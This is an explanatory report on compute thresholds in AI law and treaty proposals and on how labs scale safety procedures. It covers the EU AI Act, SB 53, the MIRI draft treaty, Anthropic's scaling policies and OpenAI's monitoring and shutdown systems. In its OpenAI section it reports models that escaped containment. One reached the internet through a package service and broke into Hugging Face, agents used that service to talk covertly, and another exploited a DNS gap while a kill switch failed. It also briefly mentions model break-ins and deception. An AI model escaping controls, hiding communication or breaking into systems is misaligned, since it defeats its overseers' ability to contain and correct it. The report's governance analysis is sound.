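The lower European level is 10^23 FLOP. It comes from non-binding guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued in July 2025 to explain how it interprets the AI Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model above this level normally counts as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, images or video. Its provider, whoever puts it on the EU market under their own name, must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the model under a genuinely free licence is exempt from the first two duties.

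One chip running at 10^14 FLOP per second would need 32 years to reach 10^23 FLOP, so nobody will reach this threshold at home. A university could, because renting that much compute costs roughly $170,000 to $280,000 at current prices. The Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, but a university that released its model for general use would probably have to write the copyright policy and the data summary.

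The Act itself sets the upper level, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above this level matches the most advanced models and classes it as posing "systemic risk". The provider doesn't need permission to train such a model, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding the level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

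A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is weaker than its compute suggests, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it is as capable as the leading models. That power matters for a strong model like Kimi K2.5, which is probably below the threshold.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated this October), it will take full effect in 2028.

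#### People who modify a model

Someone who modifies an existing model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, and then has to document only the changes. For Llama 3 8B, a third is about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half a million times the compute used to fine-tune the model overnight on a laptop.

People who modify a model often don't know how much compute the original took to train. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, those who can't estimate it should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. For Llama 3 8B, this fallback threshold is about seven times lower than the one based on its actual training compute.

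A threshold of one third is still very high. DeepSeek turned a base model into the much stronger R1-Zero with about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. A company that did the same to somebody else's model would stay below the threshold.

### American rules, past and present

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report how they protected the model's parameters and what their safety tests had found. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a rated speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

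The order's reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23 FLOP, the only one in the order that a university could realistically have crossed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A month later, the Arc Institute released Evo 2, whose largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, its training took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twenty times the revoked threshold.

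California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. When they release such a model, they must publish a report covering matters like its intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

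California's count includes a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the duties apply only to a developer that used the 10^26 operations itself, so a person who downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it has none. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which sets a disputed threshold of 10^25, is less clear on this point.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP may already be too high for some of the models it was meant to cover. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, as Anthropic's co-founder has stated, SB 53 didn't require release reports for them, though Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. The duty to have a risk plan is less affected, because it applies to a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold.

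New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 for compute and $500 million for revenue. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

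The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, whatever its own training compute, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. It would have applied to a company that cheaply trained a strong model by distilling an expensive one, but not to students and hobbyists.

Congress has passed no comparable law. One Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, notes that its definition of "deploy" includes publishing an open-source system, so the duty would apply before anyone could download the model.

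### A treaty with a ban at the top

All these laws let a developer go ahead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI take the view that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards it until that changes, possibly for decades.

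The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, data and an estimate of the compute before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. Anyone could train below 10^22 FLOP without reporting anything.

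The proposed treaty would set a separate limit for existing models, because between 50 and 100 of them had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and people had downloaded many of those. Owners could keep using these models but couldn't train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. This is far stricter than the European rule, which sets its threshold at a third of the original training compute. The base model for R1-Zero took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10^23, or a fifth as much. That is below the European threshold but six times the treaty's limit.

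A single chip would need three years to reach 10^22 FLOP, so the training limits wouldn't affect laptop users. The hardware limit would affect universities, because any linked group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and many computer science departments have more than that. A department might have to move its chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

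Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips as the threshold to fit their other figures. Under optimistic assumptions, someone with 16 undeclared H100s could reach the lower compute threshold, 10^22 FLOP, in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper one, 10^24. The memory limit of 1,280 GB could also affect a few enthusiasts, because eleven linked MacBook Pros with 128 GB each would exceed it if the final text counted their processors as AI chips.

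The figures date from November 2025 and reflect that year's methods. If Ho's guess of tenfold yearly progress is right, a training run of 10^24 FLOP now achieves about what one of 10^25 FLOP did then, and a treaty signed today would need a threshold near 10^23 FLOP to give the same protection.

The draft leaves people free to run existing models because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much, but that assumption is now dated too. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes a November estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in research and development. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can do a substantial part of AI development, governments must control inference as well as training,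 which requires more invasive measures.

#### Research without a lower limit

The treaty's rules on research would apply at any level of compute. They would restrict work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered small sites, and better AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

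A student who finds a way to cut training compute by 90 per cent would probably be doing prohibited research, even on a laptop that the draft treaty does not otherwise regulate. Each country would have an agency with a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, which the student could use.

Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their proposal but think the rest fails without it. Even if the compute needed for a given ability falls only threefold a year, which is the slow estimate, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think doing so would be wrong anyway. A sudden advance worries them more than the steady trend because it could come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

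Governments would check on people through interviews, employment records, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside some organisations. How hard this is depends on how many people they need to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees. People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions, perhaps tens of millions. A government can keep in touch with the companies' technical staff but not with everyone who has basic knowledge, and the draft acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers with commonly available hardware.

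American law offers some precedent, though a shaky one, for a ban on publishing machine learning methods. Since 1946, the law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the secrecy rule violates free speech. A ban on publishing machine learning methods would affect far more people than the nuclear rule and would almost certainly end up in court.

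### A ceiling built into the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop any training run above a ceiling. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often use. The scheme lacks the MIRI draft's graded duties, and most of its obligations fall on the companies that make, sell and house chips.

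Some of the controls would be in the hardware. A chip could stop working after a fixed number of operations, or stop until its owner obtained a new licence. Its high-speed connections could also be limited to a fixed group of other chips, which would prevent anyone from assembling a larger cluster. Sellers would check who their customers were and enter each chip in a global registry, and governments could limit exports and production. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, where employers prevent most evasion by withholding tax from wages and audits catch some of the rest.

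Hardware limits would spare inspectors a lot of work, but some of these mechanisms aren't ready to use, and millions of existing chips don't have them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they see no good alternative to gathering chips in places inspectors can visit.

### Banning abilities instead of amounts

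Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gives no compute figure.

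The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

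The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, and its wording seems to cover models that leading AI companies already deploy. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the ability to automate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

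Because the bill uses the word "possess", it could, read literally, make a criminal of somebody who keeps a downloaded model on a home computer. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a gaming card in compressed form, broke into test servers in Palisade's experiments. Much weaker models can deceive humans, which is another trait the bill lists, according to Roll Call. The sponsors surely don't want to criminalize home users, since Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. A compute floor would remove most of this problem, but it would also exempt small models that are dangerous.

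Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January. Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself should be a priority for the next Congress.

### How could anyone check?

Under current laws, verification starts with the developer's own figures. A treaty between rivals would need more, because each side would suspect the other of running a secret project. Inspectors would have to find the chips and then determine what they were being used for.

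Large runs are much easier to find. The table assumes a three-month run on H100s that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and draw about 1.4 kW including cooling. The last column applies Scher and colleagues' rough judgements about how easily governments could locate sites of different sizes.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 440 MW | very high |
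| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | high |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | uncertain |
| 10^24 | 320 | 450 kW | uncertain, probably low |
| 10^23 | 32 | 45 kW | low |
| 10^22 | 3 | 4 kW | very low |

A site that draws 440 MW shows up in satellite images and electricity records, and journalists usually write about it. A run of 10^24 FLOP could fit in part of an office building, and officials would need sales records, interviews with the technicians who installed the equipment, or a tip from someone involved to find it. Three chips draw about as much power as an electric oven and could be in a spare bedroom.

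The number of places to inspect also grows as runs get smaller. The 320,000 chips behind one run of 10^27 FLOP could instead do 100,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP, each in a different building. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. That might be enough for sites with 100,000 chips, but it would be nearly useless for thousands of offices with 30 chips each. Governments could inspect more often, but they would then enter universities, small businesses and eventually homes, and most of what they found would be innocent.

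The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The 16-chip limit in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is a similar compromise, and they admit that even this limit would be challenging to enforce.

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a model or running one. Cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would help, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Another option is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training more than inference because, with the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange far more data. Reinforcement learning weakens this approach, since the model spends much of its training generating answers, which looks like ordinary use.

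A more basic weakness of the draft is that a surprise inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council. The United States and China would be its first two members, so each could block an inspection on its own soil. To make up for this, the draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who would have a right to asylum.

### Who could lower the line?

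Models trained with compute below a fixed threshold become more capable every year, so each regime needs someone with the power to change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, though Parliament and the member states can object. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

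In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. If the two disagreed, the old thresholds would return, even if they had become unsafe. A better rule would keep an emergency reduction in place until both countries agreed to lift it, although governments might then hesitate to sign the treaty.

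Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts meet regularly to review the compute ceiling. When a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best, the panel would lower the ceiling proportionally. For example, if a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP equalled one that had taken 10^25, the ceiling would fall by a factor of 2.5, plus a safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They wouldn't use such tests to trigger the pause itself, since a test can't detect a danger that nobody has thought of.

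This method only works if the panel hears about efficient models, and a company that found a way to train models with much less compute would have a strong reason to keep it secret. The MIRI draft handles this better, because inspectors would see every model trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could notice if the models were improving.

Lowering the limit eventually makes it unenforceable. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips would have to shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. At tenfold a year, it would take 14 months. From then on, the treaty would have to regulate individual graphics cards. It is meant to prevent this by stopping research that reduces the compute needed for training.

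| Law or proposal | Compute steps (FLOP) | Main duties | Laptop user or university | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 (guideline) | documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | laptop: none; university: light duties if it releases a large enough model | in force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | notice, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | none | in force |
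| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biology | reports to the government on security and test results | laptop: none; university: possibly, for biology | revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | release reports, risk plan, incident reports | none | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 and $500 million revenue | safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | none | takes effect January 2027 |
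| S. 2938 | 10^26 | federal evaluation before deployment | none | bill, not passed |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 and a revenue or spending test | independent evaluation; a court can block a model | none | draft |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | 10^22, 10^24; 10^23 for existing models | approval and monitoring, then a ban | training: none on a laptop; clusters above 16 H100s monitored; some research banned at any scale | proposal |
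| Al Ramiah and colleagues' Pause Button | one ceiling, perhaps 10^25 | no training above it; chip makers and sellers build in limits and track chips | none intended | proposal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | none given | ban on superintelligence and precursors; pause, then approval | unclear, because the wording covers possession | bill, not passed |

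## How could a laboratory's procedures rise with the scale of its work?

A laboratory can sort its projects into a few levels and set stricter rules for each higher level, so most of its staff never have to follow the strictest ones. Biologists have worked this way since the 1970s. The biggest AI companies have copied parts of the system, and OpenAI went much further in 2026 after its models twice got out of restricted environments. Sorting is harder in AI than in biology because nobody knows what a new model can do until it exists.

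### Levels borrowed from biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. They didn't know whether a common gut bacterium that carried, say, genes from a tumour virus could make people ill. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and the next year scientists met at Asilomar in California and worked out how to restart them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued guidelines in 1976 for the research it funded.

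The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. P1 was an ordinary laboratory where researchers followed good practice. At P4, researchers entered through an airlock, changed their clothes, handled the organisms in sealed cabinets and showered before they left. A second scale graded the bacteria by how poorly they would survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could trade one kind of protection for the other. For example, an experiment with random pieces of primate DNA needed either P4 and weakened bacteria, or P3 and bacteria proven to be weaker still.

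Today's biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, cover natural germs as well. Harmless laboratory bacteria belong at BSL-1, salmonella at BSL-2, tuberculosis at BSL-3 and Ebola at BSL-4. A germ's level rises if it causes severe disease, spreads through the air or has no vaccine or treatment. The level also depends on what people do with the germ. A hospital can test blood for HIV at BSL-2, but a laboratory that grows the virus in large volumes needs BSL-3.

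Biology has a rough equivalent of a compute threshold. The 1976 guidelines treated any culture of more than 10 litres as large-scale, and the NIH still has separate rules above that volume. But a larger culture of a harmless bacterium is still harmless, whereas a training run with ten times the compute produces a different and usually more capable model.

The main weakness of the analogy is that a laboratory working with Ebola knows the hazard before it begins, because doctors have seen what the virus does, while a new model has no such history. Biologists rarely create a hazard they didn't expect, though in 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding one gene to mousepox, which they hoped would make mice infertile, had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Every frontier training run, by contrast, produces a model that nobody has seen before. The rules of 1976, which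 biologists wrote while they were still guessing at the hazard, are therefore a better guide for AI than today's biosafety levels.

AI models also differ from viruses in that some have, in effect, searched for ways out of containment. An AI company usually plans to sell its model to millions of people, whereas a biologist who works with Ebola never intends it to leave the building. The company's procedures therefore have to cover the model's release as well as its containment.

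### Anthropic's levels, and what became of them

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on biosafety levels. A model moved up a level when tests showed it had a certain dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Each level had its own rules on security and release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

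The first version required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even partway through a training run, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better methods as extra operations. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a run of 10^25 FLOP using it counts as 2 × 10^25.

Testing a model at each fourfold increase in effective compute leaves long gaps between tests in a big run. Suppose a three-month run ends at 16 times the effective compute of the last model the company tested. The run passes the fourfold mark after about three weeks, and the next test isn't due until the end, more than two months later. The company needs another way to monitor the model between those tests.

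In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval between tests to six months, partly because rushing the tests made them worse. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant biological ability. AI companies will probably often have to choose precautions under this kind of uncertainty, which biologists rarely face with a known germ.

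The bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced a third version, saying it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provision for outside review. The safety levels, once central to the policy, now have an appendix of notes. Another appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a model regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps this arrangement.

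*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by one of the people who first developed such policies, explains that the old promise was meant to speed up work on protections. If a company declares that it isn't safe to train a model with ability X until protection Y is ready, its staff have a strong reason to finish Y quickly. A risk report doesn't create the same deadline, but it gives outsiders something to criticise, as long as they can trust what the company reports about itself.

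### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI tightened its procedures in response to accidents. In July 2026 one of its research models got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had never planned to release it. The model reached the internet through an internal service that fetched software packages. Agents meant to be isolated from one another also used that service as a message board.

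In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. An alert about a serious breach goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

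A comparison with a named model, rather than a FLOP count, triggers this monitoring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet European law, uses legal compute thresholds, but the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. A capability trigger catches a model that reaches Sol's level with a tenth of the compute. However, somebody has to judge what "Sol capability" means for a model that is better than Sol at hacking and worse at biology, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement. OpenAI also has to predict before a run starts whether the model will reach that level, and compute is one of the better predictors.

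The new system was soon tested. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into numbers, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

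IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough, and airlines and nuclear plants have used them for decades. This one was wrong, but having the assumption in writing was still useful because OpenAI could see at once which part of the argument had failed and which other runs relied on it. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as something the company is still working towards.

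OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find the gaps in containment first. Research can be riskier than ordinary use, partly because the models haven't finished their safety training and partly because researchers use them in unusually large groups. For example, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

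Use by staff comes next, and it is a big step because the model can now reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Containment mostly ends here, so OpenAI tests the model's alignment first and continues to monitor everything it does. Public release adds more users, some of them malicious, so OpenAI adds more testing, sometimes by outsiders, and investigates suspicious accounts. As with the bacteria of 1976, a laboratory can accept weaker containment if it has good evidence that what it contains is safe, but the evidence about a model's alignment is much less solid than a count of surviving bacteria.

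The company can now also stop a model much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button into an experiment. If Control Room itself fails, the models stop too. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to decide. In September a person was looking at the problem within about 18 minutes, but a faster shutdown helps little if that person then has to spend two hours finding out who is allowed to order it.

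### Limiting what compute is used for

Both companies use their procedures to judge whether a particular model is safe enough. Dean and Larsen would instead limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Each company would log every job with its owner, the type and number of chips, the time, and the code or data it used. It would convert each job's chip use into hours on a standard chip, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish each purpose's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures.

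In their example, a limit cuts capabilities research from 66 per cent of a company's compute to 20 per cent. Serving customers takes 51 per cent under the limit, so the company can still do business. A limit is more attractive to a company than a pause, and easier to reverse if it proves unnecessary.

If a company limits the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research, the amount can still grow as its total compute grows. A company that more than triples its total compute can devote as much to capabilities research at 20 per cent as it used to at 66 per cent. If its compute doubled every year, that would take about 21 months. To restrict the amount, the limit would have to keep falling or apply to chip-hours.

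Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version couldn't verify a slowdown if companies were trying hard to cheat, for example by using somebody else's compute. They think extra checks could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could hide 6,000 of them. In three months, those could do a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute used to train GPT-4. That is plenty for experiments, though not enough to match GPT-6 Astra.

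The log would be useful even without the limit, because a laboratory has to know which jobs are large before it can apply stricter rules to them. A laboratory that adds up all the compute behind a model will also notice when ten small jobs amount to a large one.

### A worked procedure

The table is only an illustration, and no laboratory uses it. Its compute figures are round numbers chosen to fit the reference points of 2026. Compute sets a project's minimum level, and other warning signs, such as hazardous data or freedom to act, can raise that level but not lower it.

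| Level and what belongs there | Before | During | After | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Under 10^23 FLOP and no warning signs | ten-minute checklist | ordinary logs | tell a reviewer about any surprising ability or very large saving in compute | the researcher |
| 2. 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, or a small agent with live internet access | a colleague from another project reads the plan; someone tests that the agent can reach only what it should | log of every action; spending limit | tests before anyone shares the parameters | anyone on the project, or the reviewer |
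| 3. 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, or a model trained on viruses that infect people, or one expected to be able to break into well-defended systems | written safety case, approved by a committee with outside members | no live internet; automatic monitoring; tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute | one review before staff use and another before release | a safety team on call, without asking the project's leader |
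| 4. Over 10^26 FLOP, or a model expected to surpass every model the laboratory has tested | the same, plus a smaller trial run and an outside assessor's opinion | the same, plus a central halt and people on watch day and night | the same, plus outside tests and release in stages | the safety team, the outside assessor, or the monitoring system by itself |

Most parts of this procedure are borrowed from existing guidance and company policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one and be ready to pause if the protections aren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists elements that company policies share, including tests during training and before and after deployment, and conditions for halting development.

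The "before" column lists the most precautions because they disrupt the work least at that point. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing the risk work before the final training run for the same reason. A company that discovers a missing safeguard in week ten of the run has hundreds of thousands of chips sitting idle while it builds one. The "during" column is there because a test just before release comes too late to catch a model that misbehaves in training or while staff are using it, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out.

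The idea of putting outside members on the committee comes from biology, where the NIH requires an institution's biosafety committee to include at least two people with no other connection to the institution. AI companies are moving in this direction. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. They can publish what they find, though OpenAI can remove confidential details and ask for delays. They cannot stop a run, but the procedures in the table would give them that power.

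At levels 3 and 4, anyone listed in the last column should be able to halt the work alone, but only the committee should be able to let it continue. A false alarm would then waste a few hours of computing, whereas requiring agreement before a halt could lead to much greater harm if the alarm were real.

Nearly all students, hobbyists and university groups would stay at level 1, where the procedure takes ten minutes. The student with a method that cuts training compute by 90 per cent would also start there. The only protection is the request to tell somebody about a very large reduction, and it depends entirely on the student's goodwill.

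### What does concentrated care cost?

If a laboratory makes some share of its work more expensive and leaves the rest alone, then

new total cost = 1 + share × (multiple − 1)

where 1 is the old total and the multiple is how many times dearer the careful work becomes. Making 0.1 per cent of the work 100 times dearer gives 1 + 0.001 × 99, or 1.099, a rise of about 10 per cent. For a university department that runs a thousand projects a year at $5,000 each, one project could cost $500,000 and the department's total would go from $5 million to just under $5.5 million.

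| Share of work that gets extra care | How many times dearer it becomes | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 10% |
| 100% | 100 | 9,900% |

The arithmetic strongly favours sorting projects, but only if the sorting is accurate. If reviewers mistakenly send another 1 per cent of harmless work to the expensive level, along with the 0.1 per cent that needs it, the rise in cost goes from 10 per cent to 109 per cent, nearly all of it wasted. Having several levels helps, because reviewers can send doubtful cases to level 2 first.

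The calculation is also different inside a frontier company. Its dangerous runs are a tiny share of its projects but a large share of its compute, and nobody can make two-thirds of a data centre's work 100 times more expensive. The company can, however, add a modest overhead to a lot of work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors. If half of a company's compute were monitored inference, its total compute would rise by 10 per cent, the same as in the first row. The company has to reserve the very expensive precautions for a few actions within the big runs, such as giving a model the password to a live system.

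### Levels that a company sets for itself

A company that writes its own rules can rewrite them when a rival gets ahead. The third version of Anthropic's rules is the obvious example. OpenAI also added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company can reasonably cite the others' conduct to justify its own. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic saw no need to do the same, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), although it had disclosed break-ins by its own models less than three weeks earlier.

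*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, narrowly sides with Anthropic. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it would still rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave promises in place that it won't follow. That is a fair judgement of Anthropic, but it also concedes that the original idea of companies binding themselves in advance gave way to competition in less than three years.

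Loosening a rule can be reasonable. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed no special containment, because years of work had shown no sign of the hazards people feared. Anthropic's change had more to do with its position among competitors than with new evidence about risk, and nothing learned since 2023 suggests that frontier models are safer than people thought then.

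OpenAI's pauses, however, are evidence that a company will delay important work even when no law requires it to. But all except the hold on the largest run lasted two weeks or less, and they followed embarrassing accidents. They are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year because a committee was unconvinced by a safety case.

California's law helps a little because it requires the largest developers to follow the plans they publish, though they can change those plans if they publish the new version and give reasons. Shared limits would deal with competition between developers more directly, and the companies have started to ask for them. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

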